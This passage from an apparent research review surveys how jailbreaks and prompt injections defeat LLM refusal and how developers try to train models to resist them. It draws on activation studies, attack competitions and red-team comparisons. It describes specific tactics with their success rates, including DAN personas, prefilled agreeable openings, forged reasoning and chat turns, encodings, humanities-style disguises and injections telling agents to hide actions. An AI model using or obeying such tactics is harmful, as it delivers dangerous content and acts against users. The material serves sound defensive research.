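*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at individual tactics. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a collection of known jailbreaks, then looked for the main directions in which its activations had changed. The largest direction predicted refusal. Of the smaller ones, one responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional", another responded to the name ChatGPT in a role-play prompt, and a third was linked to recognizing PAIR, an attack in which a language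 model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. In a worked example, the direction for fictional framing slightly reduced the main refusal signal, while the other two raised it.

This suggests that a model can learn separate features for separate tactics, which feed into a common refusal signal. However, Pan and colleagues had trained their model on these same jailbreaks. A target without such training may lack these features, leaving a specific gap that an attacker could find.

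*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern across different reasons to refuse, such as safety or lack of ability. Eleven types of refusal had distinct directions, but steering a model along them gave much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much. The paper proposes that these types share a core of refusal features, while other features mostly shape the style of the refusal.

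### Recognizing harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Harmful requests produced similar activations at the last token of the user's request, whether or not the model went on to refuse, while at the last token of the fixed template text that follows, activations were similar for requests the model would refuse, whether or not they were harmful.

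To test the difference between the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is ambiguous because, as they explained to a reader online, the refusal direction mostly promotes words of refusal, and "No" can be one of them. The model may still have judged the request harmless, or the added direction may have produced the word.

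Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high, so the target apparently represented the request as harmful but complied anyway. Zhao and colleagues used this to build Latent Guard, a detector that reads the harmfulness signal directly. On persuasive jailbreaks against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. Failures to act on recognized harm may therefore affect more topics than failures to recognize it.

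The clearest case of a model detecting harm but still answering is when an attacker supplies the opening of its answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) started Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers with a short agreeable phrase, which cut its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, gave the requests the model answered an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1. The phrase could not have lowered this score, because the model processes the request before the phrase. It is more informative to ask why the signal failed to cause a refusal.

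Kwon added the harm direction back to the activations during the answer, which restored refusal for 48% of requests, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. Adding it only during the first half of the answer restored refusal for 42%, and only during the second half for 6%, even at double strength. The supplied opening evidently overrides refusal early in the answer.

Kwon then blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the supplied opening. In a base model with no safety training, this cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. So the opening works mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text. This supports the view that continuation priming exploits a general weakness, though Kwon ran the detailed experiments on small models.

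Requiring a particular answer format may work differently. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1 8B often refused open questions about hazardous knowledge but almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form. For questions the model usually refused when open, the similarity of its activations to the refusal direction was about 0.11 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The instruction to answer with a letter caused more of this change than the list of options did.

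Epifantsev and colleagues then switched off ten attention heads that promote the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal's first word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, but these heads explain only a small part of the missing refusals, and the effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B. The researchers measured the refusal signal but not the harm signal, so the model may still have represented the questions as hazardous.

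### Persona, rewriting and disguise in one model

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how three kinds of attack affect the internals of the same models. DAN is a well-known persona prompt that tells the target it has no rules, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. The table shows measurements from a late layer of Llama-3.1 8B for successful attacks.

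| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | present | suppressed | strong |
| PAIR (rewriting) | suppressed | present | strong |
| CodeAttack (disguise) | suppressed | suppressed | weaker |

This is the best direct evidence that different tactics defeat refusal in different ways. The target seems to detect the harm in DAN prompts and comply anyway, whereas with CodeAttack it seems to detect the harm only weakly, and not until it is writing the answer.

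The result for PAIR is puzzling because the target complied even though the refusal signal was present. Chua and colleagues computed their refusal direction from averages at each layer, and it may no longer control what the model does in this late layer. The signals during the answer are also hard to compare between attacks, because the researchers measured each attack's signal at the token where it peaked.

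If the target registers harm and complies, a developer can train it to act on what it already represents. If it doesn't register the harm, the developer has to improve recognition, for instance with disguised examples, or use a monitor that reads the answer. HARC, the fine-tuning method that Chua and colleagues propose, is a repair of the first kind. For a harmful prompt, it adds the penalty

max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_ref),

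where *p*_harm and *p*_ref are the activations' similarities to the two directions and *m* is a chosen threshold. The penalty disappears only when both similarities reach *m*. For harmless prompts, the method penalizes any positive similarity, and it applies the same rules during the answer.

The training data consisted of ordinary harmful and harmless requests. The table compares HARC with standard fine-tuning on the same data, again for Llama-3.1 8B.

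| Test | Before | Standard fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

The first four rows are attack success rates. HARC helped least against CodeAttack, as we would expect if there was little harm signal to strengthen. But standard fine-tuning worked about as well as HARC against PAIR and persuasion without linking the two directions, so the link may not be what stopped those attacks. HARC's clearer advantage is that it did not increase refusals of harmless requests.

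The pattern was similar in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, where HARC reduced CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2% and the other three attacks' rates to below 1%. Chua and colleagues did not report DAN's success rate after the repair, so the evidence that it works on persona attacks comes from the activations, which moved toward those of plainly harmful requests.

### Whether one attack type predicts another

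Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) covered many more tactics in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, producing a dataset of 10,800 attempts (presumably including the unmodified requests). The methods included prescribed openings, misspelled text and prompts with many examples of compliance. The targets were five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

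The median method succeeded on only 2% to 26% of requests, depending on the model. The best method also varied by model. A persona worked best on Ministral 8B, with a success rate above 90%, and a prescribed opening worked best on Qwen2.5 7B, with a rate above 60%. For Gemma 7B, the best method was to request a Wikipedia-style article, which succeeded 35% of the time.

The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether an attack would succeed. The linear probe gives each activation value a weight and adds up the results. The two nonlinear probes, a small neural network with one hidden layer and a small transformer, can detect combinations of values. When the test prompts came from the same attack types as the training prompts, accuracy was above 80% for three targets and at least 70% for the other two.

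They then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attack types and tested each probe on the type left out. If all attacks relied on the same features, each probe should predict which attacks of the left-out type succeed. The table gives average accuracy, where guessing would be right about half the time.

| Target | Linear | Small neural network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47% | 52% | 61% |
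| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 51% | 48% |

These averages seem to include one probe with nothing left out, so the true figures may be slightly lower. Ministral, the exception, is also the model that Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different attacks rely on different features, and that no simple universal feature explains jailbreaks.

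The poor transfer may also reflect a difference in the proportion of successes between the training and test data. The researchers balanced successes and failures in the training data, but the left-out sets apparently contained all 300 attempts for an attack. Suppose a new attack succeeds 10% of the time, and a probe ranks every successful prompt above every failed one but predicts success for half of them all. The probe's accuracy would be only 60%, even though it had found a useful shared feature. Measuring how well the probes rank prompts would distinguish this problem from a real difference in mechanism.

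Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change behavior. With a linear probe, they shifted each activation **h** along the probe's weights **w**:

**h**′ = **h** ± α**w**.

With a nonlinear probe, they repeatedly moved the activation in whichever direction most reduced the probe's error *L* relative to a chosen prediction:

**h**′ = **h** − η ∂*L*/∂**h**.

Here α and η set the size of the change. The researchers chose settings that roughly preserved the models' scores on a general knowledge test.

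On 100 plain harmful requests, the five models complied 21.0% of the time on average. Pushing the activations toward the small neural network's prediction of success raised this to 41.0%, and pushing them toward failure lowered it to 4.8%. The effects were smaller with the linear probe (27.8% and 15.2%) and the transformer probe (24.4% and 12.8%). Safety fine-tuning on the probes' training data lowered compliance to 11.8%.

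So the features that the small neural network found probably affect compliance, although the main comparison doesn't include random changes of the same size. The experiment also complicates the conclusion about separate mechanisms, because the probes, which were trained on all the attack types together, changed the answers even to requests that used no attack. Different tactics may begin with different features and still influence compliance through something they share, much as in the model that Pan and colleagues studied.

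### Harm or wording

All this depends on whether a "harm signal" represents harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests and got over 98% accuracy on familiar datasets. On unfamiliar ones, the probes often missed most harmful requests, and one probe on Llama-3.1 70B detected only 0.4% of them.

The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the requests but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on Llama-3.1 8B correctly classified only 20.6% of one such set as harmless. When the researchers reworded the same harmless questions, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probes had learned the typical phrasing of a harmful request more than its meaning.

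This doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues, who used a different token position and showed that their direction changes a model's judgment. Kwon's probe also handled harmless requests with alarming wording fairly well, wrongly flagging 12% of them. But harmful requests with unfamiliar phrasing received an average score of only 0.49, compared with 0.97 for those with familiar phrasing.

Wording could explain much of the pattern in the *HARC* comparison. Chua and colleagues derived their harm direction from a standard set of blunt requests. A DAN prompt usually contains the original request word for word, PAIR rewrites it, and CodeAttack breaks it up inside a program. A signal that tracked only the original phrasing would be strong for DAN and weak for the other two, even if the model interpreted all three equally well.

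The studies also provide little evidence about the tactics that trained attackers develop. They mostly use open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their jailbreaks come from people, templates or older automated methods. PAIR is the closest to a trained attacker, but its attacker model isn't trained on its successful attacks.

The prompts that Burzyński and colleagues collected would make a good test, because their attacker switched from villain prompts to tutor prompts and its target, Gemma, is an open-weight model. A researcher could measure the harm and refusal signals for each prompt, then do the same with a harmless subject in the same setting. If the harm signal is high for the villain prompts and lower for the tutor prompts, the attacker has probably moved from overpowering refusal to avoiding recognition. If the tutor prompts produce an equally low harm signal for dangerous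 and harmless subjects, Gemma has failed to distinguish them. If the signal is clearly higher for the dangerous subject and Gemma still answers, the weakness is between recognition and refusal.

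## How human jailbreakers compare

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people soon posted jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. Professionals and contest entrants have since written many more. Human tactics that trained attackers also use may point to weaknesses that almost any attacker would find, and the rest show gaps in the automated attackers' search.

### How researchers catalogued human tactics

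For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people between December 2022 and January 2023, starting with those most active in online discussions of jailbreaking. The group included machine learning researchers, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Most attacked chatbots out of curiosity or for fun. The researchers derived 12 strategies and 35 more specific techniques from the interviews. But the interviewees used the same forums and recommended one another to the researchers, so their methods are not 28 independent discoveries.

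Other researchers have sorted jailbreak prompts by type. Inie and colleagues mention a set of 78 prompts from one website, which its collectors divided into ten patterns. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) also starts from jailbreaks that real users tried. In HackAPrompt, a public contest, almost every task was to make a model print a fixed phrase. Inie and colleagues suspect that this goal influenced the entrants' strategies. A contest's rules can shape people's tactics in much the same way that a reward shapes a trained attacker's.

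Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, published 537 successful jailbreak conversations by paid red-teamers. The red-teamers labeled each conversation with its main tactic, using a list of seven developed over dozens of commercial projects. The broadest, "request framing", covers fiction, role-play, false premises, urgency and emotional appeals.

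The largest catalogue comes from a public competition in late 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents based on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Each entrant saw the conversation so far and wrote text for one fixed place in it, such as an email or a product review. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it.

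A language model described up to eight strategies in each of these attacks, producing over 150,000 descriptions. A clustering algorithm grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, a second model condensed the clusters into a short list, and the researchers edited this down to 27 strategies. They then labeled all the attempts, including the failures, with an average of four strategies each.

This catalogue is especially useful because it includes failures. The trained attackers' lists mostly describe successes, so they can't show whether a tactic helps. The table gives about half of the 27 strategies.

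| Strategy | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning | 5% | 4.3% |
| Telling the agent not to think critically | 5% | 4.1% |
| Forged chat turns | 21% | 3.7% |
| Simulation, game or fiction | 3% | 3.7% |
| Claiming a valid justification | 51% | 3.5% |
| Impersonating the user or an authority | 41% | 3.4% |
| Encoded or hidden text | 9% | 3.4% |
| Giving the agent a new persona | 5% | 3.3% |
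| Presenting the action as a required step | 15% | 3.1% |
| Telling the agent to hide the action | 44% | 3.0% |
| Redefining words | 13% | 1.9% |
| Switching languages | under 1% | 1.9% |
| Emotional appeals | under 1% | 1.6% |
| All attempts | 100% | 3.2% |

The most popular strategies were not the most successful. Attackers claimed a justification in half of all attempts and used forged reasoning in only one in twenty, though forged reasoning had the highest success rate. They often told the model to hide the action, presumably because the rules required concealment.

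Success rates varied far more by target than by strategy. They ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 24 of the 27 strategies had rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. The true differences between strategies are probably larger, because each attempt counts toward about four strategies. A strategy could also look better than it is if skilled entrants favored it or used it mostly on weak targets.

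In the strategy library of the injection system PIMiner, the largest strategy presents the malicious action as a required step. When people used this strategy, their success rate was about average. PIMiner may have written such attacks more skillfully than most people did, or it may have kept using the strategy because it did better than the others early on.

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models to test how well they transfer. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus. This looks more like a general difference in robustness than a set of separate weaknesses. Many attacks also failed when replayed on the model they had originally beaten, so a single failure on another model is weak evidence about the tactic.

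### Tactics on both sides

The next table matches the six groups of learned tactics with the two most detailed human catalogues, and then lists tactics that fit none of the groups. The second column counts clear cases in the five automated attackers' lists.

| Group | Automated attackers | Li, Han and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and role | 4 of 5 | Role-play, villain characters | New persona, impersonation |
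| Legitimate purpose or fiction | 3 of 5 | Fiction, hypotheticals, educational purposes | Justifications, simulations |
| Continuation and dictated format | 3 of 5 | Echoing, dictated phrases, output formats | Forged reasoning, forged chat turns, scripted replies |
| False premise or false authority | 3 of 5 | False premises, appeals to authority | Fake system messages, errors and endorsements |
| Gradual steering over several turns | 1 of 5 | Harmless steps toward a harmful request | Not possible in one turn |
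| Disguised wording | 2 of 5 | Codes, foreign languages, synonyms | Codes, other languages, redefined words |
| Pressure | partly | Urgency, emotional appeals | Urgency, emotional appeals, rewards and threats |
| Asking directly | none | yes | none |
| Reversed meanings | none | yes | none |
| Instructions that take effect later | none | none | yes |
| Exploiting an unclear rule or its checker | 1 of 5 | none | none |

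All six groups have human counterparts, so the trained attackers' broad ideas are not new. The only row without a human counterpart covers GPT-Red's "edge case" attacks, which exploit ambiguous instructions and the programs that check them. The training environment partly explains this gap, because a person talking to a chatbot usually has no such program to exploit.

GPT-Red differs from people more in how it searches. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the target had to classify the first car brand in a message, and GPT-Red tried to make it ignore a brand by labeling that brand as database text. GPT-Red wrote a short program that tested five versions of the attack five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked only once, so it submitted one of the four. A person could run the same tests, but few would do so for every attack.

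Direct requests are missing from the automated lists because researchers usually give attackers goals that the target already refuses, and because nobody would call a plain request a tactic. The professionals still found that direct requests worked against all four of the defended models they attacked, sometimes after repeated attempts.

In a tactic that professional red-teamers call "Opposite Day", the attacker tells the target that everything now means its opposite. In a survey, some red-teamers described it as their most reliable method against two of the defenses and nearly useless against a third, where asking for a "trolling" tone worked instead. All three defenses were built on the same model, Llama 3 8B, so the difference probably came from the added safety training. These are the impressions of a few people who chose to answer, but they are consistent with each defense having its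 own gap. An automated attacker that never tries reversing meanings would miss the weakness this tactic exploits in the first two defenses.

### Contests between people and machines

Li, Han and colleagues also ran the first of three direct comparisons. Their professionals had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests, and a second or third person sometimes started over. Human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN, on the same requests. The combined rate for these attacks is the share of requests on which at least one of the six succeeded.

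| Defense added to Llama 3 8B | Professionals | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR, which disrupts the activations behind harmful answers | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT, which trains against disturbed activations | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% |

The professionals also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against CYGNET, a commercial defense. Its developers had reported that automated attacks that changed only the prompt's text never succeeded, and that one that altered the model's internal representation of the input succeeded 7.9% of the time. The low automated success rates therefore poorly predicted how well the model would resist people.

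For another test, the researchers applied an unlearning method to Llama 3 8B to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The professionals recovered answers to about 11 more of the 43 test questions than the six automated attacks combined, a difference of 25.6 percentage points. They had no technical background in biosecurity, but they had 240 hours in total, or more than five hours per question on average.

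The professionals could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had only one turn, so the results don't isolate the difference between people and machines. About 92% of the professionals' successes on harmful requests took more than one turn. The six automated attacks also date from 2023 or earlier, and none trains an attacker by reinforcement learning. DialTree, which does, came a year after the study. When it could hold a conversation, its average success rate was within the professionals' range, though the targets and the judge were different. Li, Han and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that human red-teaming is superior.

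In the second comparison, human competitors and an automated search both attacked agents that read untrusted text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an online competition with over 500 entrants and a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier injections after seeing how the target had responded. The competition and the search shared 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a target model and a defense. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of scenarios with up to 800 queries each.

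But "at least one person" is a generous standard. If 100 people each had a 5% chance in a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time, and the search had only a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues also warn that entrants differed widely in skill and effort, and that a human attempt costs far more than an automated one. The competition also paid for short attacks, while nothing in the search favored them. These results suggest that one run of the search was about as good as a very capable person, and that a crowd was better than either.

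By 2026, the advantage had shifted from people to models. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe and had models write new attacks on GPT-5.1 to replace the human-written ones. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human entries when it couldn't test its attacks on the target, and did much better when it could. GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained to use such tests, did best, substantially outperforming the people.

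Entrants in the competition could also test their attacks, but not necessarily on the same target. Of the 2,679 successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected in their benchmark, only 109 had originally worked on GPT-5.1. If the human score comes from replaying attacks like these, it is based mostly on attacks written for other models, while GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.1.

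Wallace and colleagues add that people might find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. In this contest, people had already decided where the attacker could insert text and what harm to attempt, so GPT-Red only had to write the text. Its success shows that it is very good at carrying out an attack it is given, a narrower skill than noticing that an attack is possible.

### Requests in unfamiliar forms

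People have found it useful to put a harmful request in a form that the target's refusal training may not have covered. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, measured how well this works on 31 models from 11 providers. The same lab had earlier tried verse and tales. For the benchmark, the researchers took harmful requests from a standard safety test and had a language model hide them in five kinds of text. The target might have to analyze the plot of a tale, translate bureaucratic jargon, interpret a fragmentary text, settle a theological debate or psychoanalyze the author of a rambling memoir.

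The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, and the rewritten ones succeeded 55.75% of the time overall. The theological debate worked best, at about 65%, and the memoir worked least well, at about 37%. Success rates rose for every provider, but by very different amounts. Anthropic's models gave harmful answers to 16.73% of the rewritten requests, OpenAI's to about 42%, and those of several other providers to over 65%. Safety training can evidently make models less vulnerable to such rewriting.

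Galisai and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognize harm in an unfamiliar style. However, their rewriting also gives the target an elaborate task whose natural result is a set of instructions, so helpfulness may also compete with refusal. A researcher could separate the two effects by testing the same task with the request in plain words, then the same style without the task. The judges counted any answer with instructions or technical details that could enable harm as a success, a looser standard than the one Burzyński and colleagues used for their trained attackers.

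Andriushchenko and Flammarion also got past many refusals with past-tense questions, and Wei and colleagues did so with Base64. Among the trained attackers, however, only DialTree and GPT-Red clearly disguise their wording, with tactics such as mixed languages and character codes. No list of the trained attackers' tactics includes past-tense questions or scholarly puzzles.

Part of the reason may be the pressure to write natural text. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, whose attacker learned to guess prompts from answers, penalized prompts that the target found improbable. When both weights in their objective are 1, the best possible attacker uses a form *F* in proportion to

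P_target(*F*) × (average success of prompts in form *F*),

where P_target(*F*) is the total probability that the target gives to prompts in that form, and success means the probability of the wanted answer. Suppose the target finds role-play 1,000 times as probable as a theological debate. If role-play succeeds 10% of the time and the debate 60%, the attacker will still write about 167 role-plays for every debate. The theological prompt may be perfectly fluent, but it is a rare kind of text.

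The judges' rules have a similar effect. Wallace and colleagues rejected jailbreaks that didn't resemble plausible user conversations, which would probably exclude most theological puzzles. Burzyński and colleagues required complete practical detail, which would penalize attacks whose form makes the answer worse. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that ciphers and rare languages can have this effect, so an attack in cipher might get past the refusal and still earn very little.

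Automated attackers use odd forms when the rules allow them. When GPT-Red had to make the target break a developer's rule and a program checked the result, it wrote prompts with circled numerals, character codes and unexpected languages. Nasr and colleagues' search also tried several encodings, misspellings, multiple languages and poems without any specific prompting. Yet the successful injections they print are almost all in plain, official-sounding English. Injections usually have no dangerous subject to disguise. In the competition, similarly, switching languages was among the least successful strategies, and encoding did only slightly better than average.

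The pressure toward natural text can't explain why trained attackers missed the past tense. A question about how people used to do something is fluent and plausible, and most of the judges would allow it. Most of the people who discovered the past-tense and humanities attacks were researchers who had a hypothesis about how refusal generalizes and tested it systematically. In both cases, a language model could do the rewriting once it was given the form to use. The trained attackers lacked the idea of using these forms, and their reward did little to encourage a search for them.

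### Shared sources

The overlap between human and learned tactics does not by itself confirm that targets have these weaknesses. Most attacker models learned from text that includes human jailbreaks and discussions of them, so they could reproduce role-play or false authority without discovering anything about the target. Some draw on human prompts more directly, such as the attacker that first imitated prompts from WildChat users.

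Language models also influence human jailbreakers. One professional described using a chatbot to write fake scholarly articles, which then misled CYGNET about what was true or harmless. Language models also did much of the sorting that produced the competition's 27 strategies. They may have described unusual attacks in terms of familiar ones, which would make human and learned tactics look more alike than they are.

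Human attackers also copy each other. The most widely successful template in the competition presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. A single entrant wrote all 63 of the successful attacks that used it, making minor variations that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that entrants may have arrived at similar templates because they knew the same techniques. The 63 successes therefore shouldn't be counted as 63 independent searches, nor the 464 entrants as 464.

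An attacker model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release would provide a cleaner comparison, because it would have seen few, if any, chatbot jailbreaks. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in early 2022 comes close. It converged on questions about being invisible, with no reported use of a persona or pretext. But its goal was only to draw offensive replies, which may not have required either. A researcher could repeat the experiment with an old base model and a current target. If the attacker still arrived at expert roles and coursework, that would be much stronger evidence that the target is weak against those approaches.

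Forged reasoning is probably the best evidence of this kind. Chat models that write out their reasoning became common only after late 2024, so attacker models had seen much less text about imitating that reasoning than about role-play. Entrants in the competition used forged reasoning in late 2025, before Ye and colleagues or the GPT-Red team, who each discovered it independently, had published their findings. Dziemian and colleagues caution that most of the models in the competition had their reasoning turned off, so the attack may work somewhat differently on models that reason first. Even so, several groups of people and at least one trained attacker found this tactic with relatively little time to learn it from one another. A real weakness in the targets is therefore a more likely explanation for forged reasoning than for role-play.

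## Whether training against a tactic closes the gap

If forged reasoning works because of a weakness in the target model, a developer should be able to train that weakness away, and the training's other effects would help show what the weakness was. If the model then resists forged reasoning but other tactics work as well as before, the training has closed a specific gap. If it also resists tactics that weren't in its training, those tactics probably exploited the same weakness.

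Over-refusal complicates this test. A model can learn to refuse anything that resembles the trained attack, even harmless requests. It can also become more cautious about everything, which lowers the success rate of every tactic and makes it look as if training fixed a general weakness. Researchers therefore have to test harmless requests too.

| What the training did | Trained tactic | Other tactics | Harmless requests |
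|---|---|---|---|
| Closed a specific gap | fails | work as before | answered |
| Repaired a general weakness | fails | work less often | answered |
| Taught the model to refuse the tactic's form | fails | work as before | refused in that form |
| Made the model more cautious overall | fails | work less often | refused more often |

Training against one tactic is more likely to have closed the gap if the model also resists other tactics. The original tactic may exploit a general weakness, and if the model learns only to recognize that tactic, attackers can still exploit the weakness with others.

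### Self-play at OpenAI

In the largest experiment of this kind, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-Red and several defender models at the same time, a method called self-play. In each round, the system chooses a task for a defender, a place where GPT-Red may insert text, and a harmful goal, such as leaking a key. GPT-Red tries out versions of its attack on the defender and submits one. Automatic checks give a reward of zero to attacks that break the rules. The defender then does its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the task. If defenders didn't have to complete the task, they could do well by ignoring every email and web page.

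In a smaller run, the attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly as the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Each fix was evidently narrow enough that some other strategy still worked. But over the whole run, the defender's resistance to held-out attacks rose almost steadily, and it ended higher than that of defenders trained against a fixed attacker model.

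OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, a production model released in 2026. Wallace and colleagues sorted the attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each kind of task, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out sets. Some test cases were ambiguous or mislabeled, so a perfect score was not always possible.

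GPT-Red also attacked each model in the scenarios from the 2025 injection competition, and it could test its attacks first. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted all of the attacks that human competitors had written, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. This perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because most of those attacks originally succeeded on models other than OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

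None of these tests withheld a tactic from training to see whether the model would resist it anyway. The tests with stronger attacks, held-out datasets and coding tasks all used attacks from GPT-Red, with whatever habits it had. The human-written attacks also used forged reasoning and false authority. Resistance spread to stronger attacks and new settings, but we can't tell whether it would spread to a tactic that GPT-Red never used. GPT-Red had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better than GPT-Red did.

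The results for forged reasoning look more like the repair of a specific gap. GPT-5.1 had substantial training against other injections, but forged-reasoning attacks still nearly always worked on it. GPT-5.6, whose training included forged reasoning, resisted 95.9% of those attacks. The two models differ in many other ways, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may not explain the whole improvement.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, and the published robustness results for GPT-5.6 all concern injections, so those results are only indirect evidence about refusal training. Wallace and colleagues measured over-refusal but give no figures for it, so the results don't rule out the predictions in the last two rows of the table.

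### Teaching a model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training applies more directly to jailbreaks. A model often refuses a plain harmful request but answers the same request in disguise, so the developer trains the model to respond to the disguised request with the refusal it gave to the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, disguised requests by using role-play, adding text before or after them, or hiding them in a long list of harmless requests. They kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

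They tried two versions of the method. In the first, they fine-tuned the model to give the same reply to both requests. In the second, they trained it to have the same activations for both, by reducing the average of

‖**h**(disguised) − **h**₀(plain)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that the two prompts share. Here **h** is an activation of the model in training and **h**₀ is one from the original model.

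Matching the replies cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. The average success rate across two benchmarks after training was 5.7% with matched replies and 38.1% with matched activations.

The tests mixed disguises from the training data with new ones, and Irpan and colleagues don't give separate success rates for the two. If half of the test prompts had new disguises, an overall rate of 2.9% would mean that the new ones worked at most 5.8% of the time, and resistance would have generalized well. If only a twentieth of the prompts had them, the new disguises could still have worked 58% of the time. Even a low rate on new disguises would be weaker evidence of generalization if they closely resembled the old ones.

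Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that fine-tuning on fixed replies makes a model memorize particular disguises. In their method, the model in training (the student) writes its own answer to the disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) sees only the plain request and scores every token of the student's answer. Training reduces

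δₖ = log p_student(*y*ₖ | disguised request, *y*₍<ₖ₎) − log p_teacher(*y*ₖ | plain request, *y*₍<ₖ₎).

Suppose the student gives the first token of a compliant reply a probability of 60%, and the teacher gives it 1%. Then δ is log 60, or about 4.1, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gives the first token of a refusal 20% and the teacher gives it 90%, δ is about −1.5, and training makes it more likely.

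The researchers trained three open models on 100 harmful requests, each set in a role-play or an invented scenario. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model and tested each attacker on 83 other requests, with up to 40 tries per request. The table shows the share of requests on which each attacker succeeded.

| Target | No added training | Fixed replies | Student's own replies |
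|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The abstract and main text give different figures for fixed replies, but they agree that the attacker almost never succeeded against the new method.

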